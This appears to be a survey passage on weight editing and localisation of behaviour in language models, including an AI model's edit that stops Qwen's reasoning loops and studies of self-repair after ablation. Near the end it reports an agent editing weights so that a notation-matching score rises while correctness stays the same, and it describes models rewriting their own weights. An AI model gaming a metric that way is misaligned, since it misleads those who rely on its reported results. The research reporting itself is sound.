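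An independent researcher tested whether a trained substitute could replace a model's super weight. Setting one of OLMo-1B's two super weights to zero raised perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text from 17.4 to 2884.3. Given "Paris is in France. Tokyo is in", the model continued with "the ocean" and then repeated itself. The researcher froze all the weights and added one new vector to the matrix row that had contained the super weight, training it to make the damaged model's predictions match the original's. After 400 training steps, perplexity had fallen to 25.2. The patch had reversed about 93% of the increase in loss (the logarithm of perplexity), and the model again placed Tokyo in Japan.

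The patch did more than put the missing number back. Its norm was nearly three times that of the original row, it pointed in a mostly different direction (cosine similarity 0.13), and it worked much worse when the researcher kept only its 16 largest entries. The whole row writes to one coordinate of the stream, so many hidden units together can probably supply the signal that a single large weight used to supply. If so, the model depends on the signal rather than on that particular weight. The researcher did not try training any other row, so a repair in a different row might also have worked.

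### Word meaning under noise

Removing a super weight tests a single location. A broader method is to damage one layer at a time with random noise and see which abilities get worse. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) did this with LLaVA 1.6, a 40-layer model that takes images and text. They compared its mistakes in naming pictures with those of 88 people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

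In each test they chose one layer and between 10% and 100% of its hidden units, then multiplied each of the associated weights by its own random factor:

w′ = w(1 + ε)

Here ε is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2.0. This is heavy damage that flips the sign of about 18% to 31% of the affected weights. Across all combinations of settings and 50 random draws, the model made about 37 million attempts to name pictures.

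The patients had named the same 175 pictures in 1,007 sessions. Yang and colleagues sorted all the answers into eight types and checked whether the same pictures led patients and the model to give each type. They predicted a match for errors of meaning but not for errors of sound, because LLaVA has no stage that assembles a word from its sounds.

| Type of answer | Example for a picture of a cat | Correlation between patients and model |
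|---|---|---|
| Correct | "cat" | 0.50 |
| Related in meaning | "dog" | 0.32 |
| Related in meaning and sound | "rat" | 0.41 |
| Unrelated word | "chair" | 0.44 |
| Non-word that sounds similar | "cag" | 0.35 |
| No answer | | 0.42 |
| Real word that only sounds similar | "mat" | 0.11 |
| Invented word unlike the target | "blosk" | 0.08 |

The last two correlations are not statistically significant, as predicted. Yang and colleagues made no firm prediction about similar-sounding non-words. They suggest that, in both the model and patients, these errors depend on how hard it is to retrieve a picture's meaning.

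The damage increased smoothly with the amount of noise. The mildest settings lowered the share of correct names by about 5 to 10 percentage points, and the most severe left only 10% to 25% correct. As the noise grew, the model's probabilities became more evenly spread over its vocabulary. Its answers tended to change from correct names to related words, and then to unrelated words, silence and invented words. The model's accuracy on each picture correlated with the patients' at only 0.13 before it was damaged, and at 0.50 to 0.55 with moderate to strong noise.

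These smooth curves are averages over many pictures, so they could hide sudden failures on individual words. Even the mildest noise reduced accuracy, so the experiment can't show how large a change the model tolerates without any loss.

The layer with the greatest resemblance to the patients differed by type of answer. It was layer 22 for correct names, layer 15 for unrelated words and layer 35 for errors of meaning. This pattern fits a process spread over much of the network better than a single store of word meanings. However, it is only indirect evidence about storage, because noise in one layer disturbs everything that later layers compute from its output.

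The contrast between meaning and sound is less clear within individual layers. For errors that were real words similar only in sound, the correlation reached 0.27 at layer 19, close to the overall 0.32 for errors of meaning. Excluding cases of no answer, the model's most common error on a picture never matched the patients' most common error on that picture.

Four smaller models gave correlations of 0.21 to 0.27 for correct names, but Yang and colleagues ran them with different software, so the comparison can't show whether the effect depends on model size. All the targets were single words, so the experiment provides no evidence about where models store grammar.

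### Truthfulness and reasoning length

A trait such as truthfulness affects answers on many subjects, which makes it harder to test than the name of an object. Researchers often control traits by steering, as Wang and Veitch did when they added vectors to attention heads. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) turn the same kind of vector into permanent changes to separate parts of the network, and use the size of each change to map where the trait is concentrated.

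The vector is again a difference between two averages, here of what an attention or MLP block adds to the stream in answers that show the trait and in answers that don't. Scaled to length 1, it is the block's trait direction, v. Sun and colleagues then make a rank-one edit to each component of the block, meaning the output matrix of one attention head or one column of the last MLP matrix:

ΔW = λvkᵀ, where k = Wᵀv / ‖Wᵀv‖

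For an input h, the component already writes an amount vᵀWh along v, which is proportional to kᵀh. The edit therefore strengthens or weakens that contribution by a fixed proportion and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. Its strength, λ, depends on g, the cosine of the angle between v and the component's average output:

λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

The setting ρ limits the total amount of editing, and α controls how many components stay untouched. With ρ = 0.4 and α = 0.8, a component with g = 0.5 gets a strength of 2.25, and one with g = −0.4 gets a strength of −1. A component with g = 0.3 falls below the threshold of 0.32, so it stays unchanged.

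The best edits for truthfulness mostly changed a small number of attention heads. Edits for this trait raised the share of questions on which Llama 3 8B preferred a true answer to a plausible false one from 40.3% to 53.1%, but its average score on three unrelated tests fell from 65.8% to 62.7%. For reasoning length, the best edits changed many MLP neurons throughout the network, and attention heads mattered little. These edits shortened Qwen3-4B-Thinking's reasoning on one set of mathematics problems from an average of 6,675 tokens to 4,045.

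The shorter reasoning probably reduced accuracy somewhat. The model answered 79% of the questions correctly after the standard edit and 88% after a variant that left its reasoning longer. Over four tests, the reasoning averaged 3,467 tokens with the standard edit and 5,351 with the variant.

Sun and colleagues checked the difference between the traits by editing only attention heads or only MLP neurons. Editing heads again did more for truthfulness, and editing neurons did more to shorten reasoning. But they had searched for the best values of ρ and α separately for each trait and model, so the number of components edited partly reflects those choices. Concentrated edits weren't always necessary. When Sun and colleagues removed the setting that leaves components untouched, Llama 3 8B scored zero on the unrelated tests, but Gemma 2 2B did about as well on truthfulness and the unrelated tests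 as it had with the concentrated edit.

Steer2Edit also uses the same direction to choose components and to edit them. Wang and Veitch found that this can make the chosen attention heads seem especially important when a better edit at random heads works just as well. Without a similar test, Steer2Edit's maps show where its edits work, which may not be where the model stores the trait. The edit that stopped a small model's reasoning loops suggests that a reasoning habit can also depend on a single direction in the residual stream, even if many neurons write to it.

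Methods designed to edit facts may be too narrow to change behavioural traits. Sun and colleagues adapted AlphaEdit to change the truthfulness of Llama 3 8B by editing one MLP layer, but the truthfulness score barely changed, from 40.3% to 39.9%. AlphaEdit was a rival to their own method and wasn't designed for this task, so a better adaptation might do more.

### Subtracting two fine-tuned models

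Sun and colleagues did not test sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with users or flatter them. Fierro and Roger changed this trait without first looking for the components responsible. They fine-tune one copy of a model to show a trait and another to show its opposite, and subtract the changes in their weights:

d = (W₊ − W₀) − (W₋ − W₀) = W₊ − W₋

W₀ is the original model, and W₊ and W₋ are the two fine-tuned copies. Adding a multiple of d to the original weights strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Fine-tuning also teaches both copies things unrelated to the trait, such as the format of the training examples. Subtracting the changes in W₋ from those in W₊ cancels the changes they share. A weight that rises by 0.05 in both copies has an entry of zero in d, while a weight that rises by 0.03 in W₊ and falls by 0.03 in W₋ has an entry of 0.06.

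Fierro and Roger found that this weight steering often carried over to new kinds of input better than activation steering did, before general abilities began to decline. It could also partly undo sycophancy that a model had learned while training on another task, while preserving the model's gains on that task. These results show that a direction in weight space can control a trait, but not where the trait is stored, since d can include changes to any weights that fine-tuning updated.

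### Experts' judgement

A person's judgement may be harder to write into a model's weights than a trait such as sycophancy. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, used AlphaEdit to make Llama 3.1 8B score business proposals as each of nine experts would. The edits helped somewhat. The share of scores that exactly matched the expert's rose from 17.9% to 27.9%, and the share that were off by two points or more fell from 54.3% to 41.6%. The gains varied widely between the six qualities that the experts had scored:

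| Quality | Exact matches before editing | Best result after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Technical validity | 18.2% | 44.5% |
| Market size | 20.2% | 41.2% |
| Specificity | 29.7% | 37.6% |
| Innovativeness | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| Validity of the need | 4.1% | 8.9% |
| Competitive advantage | 11.7% | 12.9% |

These figures slightly overstate how well editing works, because they use the best average score reached at any point in a series of edits. Lin and colleagues suggest that editing works better for qualities the model can judge from the proposal alone. Market size doesn't fit this explanation well, since they had earlier said that judging it often requires outside knowledge.

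More examples and fuller descriptions did not reliably help. The first edit raised average accuracy from 16.1% to 21.7%, and accuracy reached 25.4% after six edits, but later edits gave no consistent improvement. Adding an expert's own description of their scoring criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts. LoRA fine-tuning beat editing for four experts, by as much as 26 points, while editing beat fine-tuning for the other five by at most 5 points. The large gaps in favour of fine-tuning suggest that the editing method caused some of the resistance to change, and that the model could have learned more of those experts' judgement.

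When experts rescored some of the proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of their scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. Even a model that had fully learned an expert's way of judging could therefore miss many of the exact scores.

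## A targeted edit that worked: stopping a model's reasoning loops

Reasoning loops have been much easier to change than an expert's judgement. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model with about 870 million weights, has a thinking mode in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers. In this mode it tends to repeat the same few lines until it reaches its token limit, a fault its developers warn about in its documentation. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a far more capable model, to make Qwen better at mathematics by editing its weights, without training it or computing gradients. Astra changed 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of them. Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the limit of 32,768 tokens fell from 93% to 33%.

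The MIT researchers call this approach weight-space programming. A language model works out what parts of a network compute and writes new weights accordingly, instead of adjusting them step by step through training. For the Qwen edit, Astra had a Python session with the weights loaded and could run up to 50 forward passes through Qwen, each on a batch of practice problems or short texts.

### Reversing the loop direction

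*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) explains the edit step by step, using the complete logs of Astra's work released by the MIT group. Astra first wrote four short passages of productive reasoning and a looping version of each. It ran all eight through Qwen and recorded every token's residual-stream vector at one layer. Subtracting the average vector for the productive texts from the average for the looping texts, then scaling the result to length 1, gives the loop direction, u.

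Astra then edited the last MLP matrix in layers 15 and 19. For each column wⱼ, the product uᵀwⱼ measures how far the column points along u. The edit replaces the column with

wⱼ′ = wⱼ − a(uᵀwⱼ)u

The edit multiplies the column's component along u by 1 − a and leaves the part at right angles to u unchanged. For example, if u = (1, 0) and wⱼ = (1, 2), then a = 1 changes the column to (0, 2), so it no longer writes anything along u. With a = 6 the column becomes (−5, 2), so wherever it used to push the stream towards looping, it now pushes five times as strongly in the opposite direction.

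Astra tried several strengths, testing each on a fresh batch of practice problems:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | A column that wrote +1 along u now writes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | about 9% |
| Every column, a = 1 | 0 | 33% |
| Every column, a = 2 | −1 | 43% |
| Every column, a = 3 | −2 | 48% |
| 64 columns per layer, a = 6 | −5 | 55% |
| Random direction | | 12.5% |

The 64 columns, out of 3,584 in each layer, were the ones that wrote most strongly along u on looping text. The batches differed, so small gaps between rows may be due to chance, but the overall trend is clear. Removing the component gave about half of the final improvement, and reversing it gave the rest. Reversing may help because other layers also write along u, so these two layers have to cancel those contributions too.

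The random direction did little, which suggests that u mattered and that Qwen didn't improve just because its weights were changed. But this control is incomplete because Barry's table doesn't give the random edit's strength or the number of columns it changed. Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) object in *Scalpel and Brush* that the MIT study never compared the edit with random edits of the same size.

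Measurements of the published model provide better evidence for the direction. In *A Bias in Disguise*, the independent researcher Hussamuddin Syed found that, before the edit, the 64 columns in each layer wrote 40% to 56% more along u on looping text than on reasoning that finished. On looping text, the edit lowered the cosine similarity between the stream and u from 0.21 to 0.07 at layer 15, and from 0.24 to 0.10 at layer 19. Syed also reran the edited model on MATH-500 and got 52.1%, which reproduced the main result.

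### Finding a smaller edit with a linear program

Finding u took Astra about 15 minutes. Choosing the columns and the strength took about eight hours of trial and error, and Barry noticed that a standard calculation could do this part. Every edited column changes by a multiple of u, so the whole edit is a rank-one matrix, uvᵀ, where vⱼ is the multiple for column j. The edited block then outputs

(W + uvᵀ)h = Wh + (v·h)u

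At each token, the edit adds u to the stream in the amount v·h. This amount should be strongly negative when the model is looping and close to zero when it is reasoning productively. Barry labelled tokens of both kinds in Qwen's own answers, recorded their hidden activations, and looked for the v that minimises Σⱼ|vⱼ| subject to

v·h ≤ −δ for looping tokens, and |v·h| ≤ ε for productive tokens

Here δ is the smallest acceptable push away from looping, and ε is the largest acceptable disturbance to productive reasoning. Because the conditions are linear in v, this is a linear program, which computers solve routinely. For example, if two columns have activations (2, 1) on a looping token and (0, 1) on a productive one, with δ = 1 and ε = 0, the solution is v = (−0.5, 0). This changes only the first column, which is inactive on the productive token. Minimising the sum of absolute values tends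 to set most entries of v to exactly zero, so the solution determines which columns to change as well as by how much. In practice no v met every condition, so Barry allowed some violations at a penalty.

Barry kept the eight most effective columns in each layer and solved the problem again for those. Each solution took about a minute.

| | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
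| Unedited model | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% | 0 |
| Astra's edit | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% | 130,188 |
| Linear program, Astra's u | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% | 16,291 |
| Linear program, u from Qwen's own answers | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% | 16,271 |

GSM8K tests grade-school mathematics, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions. Astra's edit changed slightly fewer than 131,072 weights because rounding left some of the edited weights unchanged. The linear program did about as well as Astra while changing an eighth as many weights. It still relied on Astra's choice of layers, so it replaced only the longest part of the search.

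Barry also found that a steering vector had the same effect. In *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (2026), ZhiW and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, describe the edit as a special case of activation steering. As the formula above shows, the edited block behaves like the original block with a multiple of a fixed vector added to its output, and the multiple depends on the current activations. They improved on Astra's edit by training v while keeping u fixed, and found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially more effective direction than Qwen's real answers. The difference was smaller in Barry's tests, where Astra's texts led by about four points on each of the two mathematics sets and had no advantage on IFEval.

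### Stopping the loops from other layers

Syed tested whether ordinary training could fix the loops with an equally small change. The training examples were correct answers that Qwen had written with thinking mode off, reformatted as short pieces of finished reasoning. Syed ranked the weights by the size of their gradients on these examples and trained only the highest-ranked ones. Changing 140 weights raised the MATH-500 score from 15.4% to 39.0% with answers limited to 4,096 tokens.

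The advantage of gradient-chosen positions over random ones depended on how many weights were trained. With 1,398 weights, the chosen positions scored 42.9% and random positions only 16.3%. With 139,750 weights, slightly more than Astra changed, the chosen positions scored 45.5% and random positions 43.4%. For this behaviour, an edit to 0.016% of the model therefore leaves enough freedom for training to succeed almost anywhere, so the small share of weights Astra changed is not evidence that the loops are stored in them. The control doesn't show that Astra's columns were arbitrary, because Astra's values were not trained.

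The trained edits also changed a different part of the network. In the edit of 1,398 weights, 64% of the changes fell in four columns of the attention output matrices in the first three layers. These columns have nearly constant activations. For instance, the activation for the column in the third layer has a mean of −2.69 and a standard deviation of 0.07, so adding a vector d to that column adds roughly −2.69d to the stream at every token. The training had in effect added a constant term, which Qwen's layers otherwise lack.

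Syed checked this by training only those four columns, then replacing the edit with three fixed vectors, one per layer, added to the unedited model. On 96 problems, the model scored 45.8% with the fixed vectors, 42.7% with the edited columns and 11.5% unedited. The vectors the four columns write are nearly at right angles to u, and the edit hardly changes how closely the stream aligns with u on looping text. So two almost unrelated changes, one in the first three layers and one in the middle of the network, can each stop the loops. Neither result shows where the loops originate. Wang and Veitch found the same problem with truthfulness.

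The model behaves differently after each edit. Under the MIT group's settings, the median answer is below 1,200 tokens after the trained 1,398-weight edit and 23,000 after Astra's. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the trained edit scores 39.5% and Astra's 6.7%. With the full 32,768, Astra's edit scores higher, at 52.1% to 45.7%. Syed's best result, 62.2%, came from adding the 139,750-weight edit at half strength to Astra's, and this combination used about half as many tokens as Astra's edit alone.

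### An ability that was already present

Qwen could already solve many of these problems. With thinking mode switched off, the unedited model scored 41.0% on MATH-500 in Syed's tests. It scored 44% to 52% with the full token limit in an independent re-run described in Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026). The rise from 7.9% to 48.1% therefore brought thinking mode roughly to the level the model reached without it. When Syed switched thinking off in Astra's edited model, it scored 37.2%, slightly below the original, although the difference could be due to chance.

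Qwen could also detect when its reasoning was complete. Syed gave the unedited model reasoning that it had finished after a trained edit, and in 94% of cases it assigned a probability above one half to ending at the same point. When the unedited model looped, it started repeating itself before reaching such a point.

The MIT group's test on a second model supports this explanation. When Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, the model's score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) considers this a fair negative control and agrees with the MIT group that the edit removes an obstacle but adds no mathematical ability. Maier also points out that the group did not try simpler remedies, such as changing how the model samples its words. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports that another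 critic found that the gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings.

The 62.2% from the combined edit is harder to explain this way, because it is well above the model's score without thinking. Syed suggests that Astra's edit improves how the model reasons, and that the weaker trained edit makes it stop once it is done. Another possibility is that long reasoning always helped Qwen on the rare occasions when it finished. Neither edit contains anything specific to mathematics that would teach the model to solve new types of problem.

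These facts make the loops an unusually good target. ROME has to supply a new answer and make it hold for every phrasing, while keeping similar subjects unchanged. Astra's edit only had to weaken one tendency, and the rest of the network could then do what it had learned in training. The tendency also showed up as a shift along one direction, which a few columns wrote much more strongly during loops than otherwise, so an edit to those columns could act mostly during loops. Because the loops ruined nearly every answer, the edit could do some damage elsewhere and still produce a large gain.

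### Repeating the search

The MIT study included only one Astra run for each budget of forward passes, and more passes did not always help. Maier notes that the run with 25 passes scored just 14.1% on MATH-500, and that its IFEval score of 39.9% was lower than the 49.0% from the run with 10 passes.

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, ran 16 new searches with Astra as the editor, each with 50 forward passes and starting from the original weights. Three of them had the same aim as the MIT study, to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics. All three edited the last MLP matrix of layer 23, the final layer, instead of layers 15 and 19:

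| Search | Values changed | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,023, in a single column | 29.45 points |
| Second | 1,037,572, by a rank-one edit | 5.00 points |
| Third | 1,981,083 | 27.30 points |

The smallest edit gave the largest gain, and the second search changed about a thousand times as many values for a sixth of that gain. The size of an edit is evidently a poor predictor of how well it works. Because the results varied so much between searches, a single search, successful or not, is weak evidence of what editing can achieve on a given model.

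The results on other tests are consistent with the edits removing an obstacle. Edits made for each task raised the small model's score by 36.72 points on IFEval and 17.11 on SciBench, a set of science problems with numerical answers. On two broad knowledge tests, one medical and one general, the best candidate edits gained less than one point, and Astra discarded them. On a scientific programming test, the model scored zero before and after editing. The mathematics edit raised the SciBench score by 20.10 points, more than the edit designed for SciBench, which would make sense if both worked mainly by letting the model finish its answers.

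Qwen3.5-9B, which has about ten times as many weights, had much less room to improve. It already scored 97.70% on MATH-500, and the three edits that Astra kept for this model raised their test scores by 1.54 to 3.03 points. Astra found a candidate edit for mathematics that gained 29.69 points on practice problems but lost 0.35 points on MATH-500, so Astra was right to keep the original weights. It made the same choice in six of the 16 searches, four of them on the larger model.

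A larger model can still have this kind of fault. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Qwen3.5-27B repeated the same sentence 549 times on one problem before it was edited. Researchers gave the model access to its own weights, its graded answers and a limited number of test runs. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, and fewer answers ran out of tokens. The model submitted an edit in only three of eight sessions and withdrew in the other five. With the same tools, the 2B model made no edit, the 4B model withdrew edits that had left it unable to solve anything, and the 9B model submitted one that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

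The researchers gave the 27B model a report showing how often its answers ran out of tokens or ended in repetition, and a ready-made function for computing W − auuᵀW, so it did not have to invent the method. The model also repaired damage unrelated to loops. In a copy of the model, the researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix with very large random numbers, and they told the model only that some values were corrupted. It found the damaged matrix and rewrote the rows, raising the copy's accuracy on mathematics from zero to 33.0%. Here too, the edit restored access to abilities the rest of the network still had.

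### Whether the editor understands the weights

The MIT group presents the Qwen edit alongside experiments in which Astra read or wrote the weights of small networks directly. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that these tasks take different skills. Astra read raw weights without tools in only three of the eight experiments, all on networks of 172,000 weights or fewer. For Qwen, it wrote Python programs and tested its ideas by running the model. ZhiW points out that the group's instructions to Astra had also mentioned looping as a possible problem, though not how to fix it.

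Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that a competent researcher would have followed the same steps: write texts with and without loops, take the difference between their activations, find the weights that contribute to it, and cut them back. In the logs that Barry describes, Astra quickly chose a sensible method and a useful direction, which takes some understanding of how transformers work, but it found the strength and the columns mostly by trial and error.

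Replications of the other experiments suggest that Astra and similar models understand something about weights, within narrow limits. Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute, asked Astra to write the weights of networks that play the video game Breakout, without tools or test runs. The networks scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 in the original study. The published network had 815 non-zero weights out of 20,486, and its units worked like on/off switches. Two models independently translated it into short Python programs that chose the same move in all 49,189 game states tested. Astra had worked out a strategy and encoded it in the weights. On handwritten digits, for which no such program exists, Astra's networks averaged 50%, while comparing each image with the average image of each digit scored 82%.

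Trained networks are harder to read than hand-written ones because their features overlap. Goworek and colleagues found that Astra could name the game a trained network played, mostly from the first layer, where the weights correspond to squares on the board. On three unfamiliar games, Astra recovered the layout but mostly missed the rules.

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) saw a similar pattern when testing Claude Opus 5.5 on image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. Ahmed reordered a network's ten outputs, moving the four vehicle classes to new positions. Claude correctly grouped those four outputs but named them according to the dataset's usual order, so all its interpretations of class pairs were wrong. Ahmed did not test editing, and concludes only that an edit that improves a score may come from search rather than understanding.

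Searching for edits that raise a score can also produce edits that don't make the model more accurate. Koltcov and colleagues had an agent edit Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct to raise its score on differential equations. The score measured how closely the notation of an answer matched a reference solution, and the model already solved 88% of one type of equation and 92% of another correctly. By changing at most 0.0084% of the weights, the agent raised the score by 24% to 32% on the first type and roughly doubled it on the second. The share of correct solutions did not change, because the model had only learned to use the reference notation.

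The agent's edits were more useful in Koltcov and colleagues' second task, sorting short comments into seven emotions. They raised the model's F1 score from 0.100 to between 0.396 and 0.451, where 1 is perfect. But when the researchers fitted an ordinary linear classifier and wrote it into the rows of weights that the agent had selected, it scored 0.424. As with Barry's linear program, a standard calculation did as well once the agent had chosen where to edit. It is still unclear whether a standard method could also have made that choice.

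Before starting such a search, it would help to know whether an ability is blocked or missing. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested whether agents could tell the difference by mixing difficult but possible edits with edits that would need knowledge the model never had. Three Claude models scored about 0.5, no better than guessing, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.26. When the task was to repair a language model, no agent came close to a fix found with gradients. The agents could run the models they were examining only a few times or not at all, and running a model can settle the question quickly. Switching off Qwen's thinking mode was enough to show that the mathematical ability was there.

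## Why a behaviour can survive an edit

Changing two matrices stopped most of Qwen's reasoning loops, but many edits change a behaviour much less than researchers expect. When researchers disable one component, later components can immediately make up part of the loss. Later layers can also damp a small change in the activations until almost none of it reaches the output. And an edit can change the answer to a direct question while the model still uses the old fact elsewhere. Knowing which of these has happened is useful because a stronger edit may overcome damping but won't change a pathway outside the edited weights.

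### Direct and total effects

The residual stream is a sum, so each attention head or MLP block adds its own share to the final score for a token such as "Seattle". This share is the component's direct effect. Its total effect is how far the score falls when researchers disable the component (ablate it) and let all the later layers recalculate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use the gap between the two to define self-repair:

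self-repair = change in the score − change in the component's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score for "Seattle", and ablation removes this contribution. If the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up for 60% of the loss.

A positive result can occur even when no other component has taken over the ablated component's function. Suppose an early component adds 1 to the score and a later one subtracts 0.7 in response. Ablating the early component also removes the later one's subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

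Even normalisation can produce self-repair. Before calculating the scores, the model divides the stream by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head that agreed with the rest of the stream usually makes the stream shorter, so the division enlarges whatever is left. If S′ is the new divisor and only the last normalisation responds, then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × old score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

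If the old score is 15, the ratio is 1.02 and the lost direct effect is 0.5, the score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss, even though the other components' outputs are unchanged.

### Backup computation

Researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 Small, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads copy "Mary" to the output, and when researchers disabled those heads, others did more of the copying. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found something similar in a seven-billion-weight model from the Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the right answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally lowered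 the score of the most likely token, also lowered it less. These two responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost score.

Some researchers had suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off units. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because their model had been trained without dropout.

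Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several models on ordinary text and found that self-repair was much less orderly. Many heads in the later layers showed it on average, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the score rose above its original level. Normalisation alone made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, a figure they treat as a rough guide. A few neurons often made up for much of the rest. When they ablated one head in Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons changed with the prompt. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens. Deleting the neurons that compensate on one prompt, along with the head, would therefore probably not prevent self-repair on other prompts.

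In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test on the same Mary and John sentences, measuring the margin between the scores for the right and wrong names. Removing the three main heads lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Because this rise alone doesn't prove that the backups preserved the answer, they removed the main heads again while freezing the backups at their original outputs, so that the backups could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57.

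Freezing is a good way to identify backup computation, but researchers need to know which components to freeze. A perfect backup might do nothing in the intact model, so ablating it there would make it look irrelevant. Gong and colleagues instead score each head by how much its effect grows once the main heads are gone:

growth = effect of removing the head after the main heads are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

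This score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage but lowered the figure to 40%, slightly worse than chance, so the result depended on which heads were missing. Freezing the eight highest-scoring heads removed 0.90 of the margin, compared with 0.27 for random heads, although the result for random heads varied widely. The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. In 11 of 12 further tests, heads with more growth tended to contribute more to the repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

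Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that backups switch on at all. They studied four models of seven to nine billion weights as they judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of just removing these neurons' signal, Ahmad and colleagues varied its strength, λ. At λ = 1 the signal had its normal value, at 0 it no longer distinguished true from false, and at −1 it had the value for the opposite verdict. A backup that responds only to a failure should stay unchanged at first and then start to contribute. What they found was closer to a straight line:

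contribution of a later component = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is how strongly the component responds to the signal. If own = 0.2 and γ = −0.5, the component lowers the correct verdict's margin by 0.3 in the intact model and raises it by 0.2 when the signal is gone. The component follows the same rule in both cases, although the change looks like a backup starting up.

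Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, meaning they worked against the signal, while the other 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the response at two intermediate strengths fairly well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model). Components whose input weights aligned more closely with the main neurons' output tended to respond more strongly.

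On the Mary and John task, seven of the ten heads that could be tested responded linearly, and all seven worked against the removed signal. *Copy Suppression* had already found part of this pattern there in 2023, attributing 39% of the self-repair to two heads that normally lower the names' scores. Gong and colleagues' backups were also already active as a group, contributing 0.57 before anything was removed. But the true-or-false experiment covers only one task at one token, and Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose output weights favoured or suppressed words for truth or falsehood, so other backups may still behave like switches.

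Under either account, disabling the component with the largest direct effect can leave most of the behaviour in place. Someone who measures only the final score can also mistake an important component for an unimportant one.

### Concepts that return after retraining

Self-repair needs no change to the weights beyond the edit itself. If a behaviour comes back only after further training, the network may have learned it again somewhere else. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, studied this in small models trained to label names of people, places and organisations. They ranked the neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, removed the top half, and retrained the model on the same labelling task. They also removed a random half of the neurons from one of the models. The F1 scores below cover names of all kinds:

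| Model and neurons removed | Before | After removal | After 2 epochs of retraining | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all its ability to label names, but recovered most of it after two epochs (passes through the training data) of retraining. The neurons most responsive to place names had been concentrated in its last layer, but after retraining they were most common two layers earlier. Many of these later neurons had previously responded to related words. For example, one that had originally responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" came to respond to "Maltese" and "Malaysian" as well.

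The move to earlier layers is less certain than the recovery. The method ranks neurons against one another, so some will always rank highest, however weakly they represent place names. In DistilGPT2, removing random neurons did more damage than removing the supposed place-name neurons, which also raises doubts about the selection. The retraining examples taught the task again, so the recovery shows that the remaining network could relearn it quickly, but doesn't show that the concept had survived the removal.

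Lo and colleagues describe the risk that briefly retraining a model after an edit can restore many kinds of skill that researchers have removed. Testing the model before and after any retraining shows whether the behaviour survived the edit or came back later.

### Later layers that damp small changes

A weight edit affects the output only by changing the activations, and later layers may hardly respond if that change is small, even when no backup has taken over and the edited component still works. This near-zero response is called an activation plateau.

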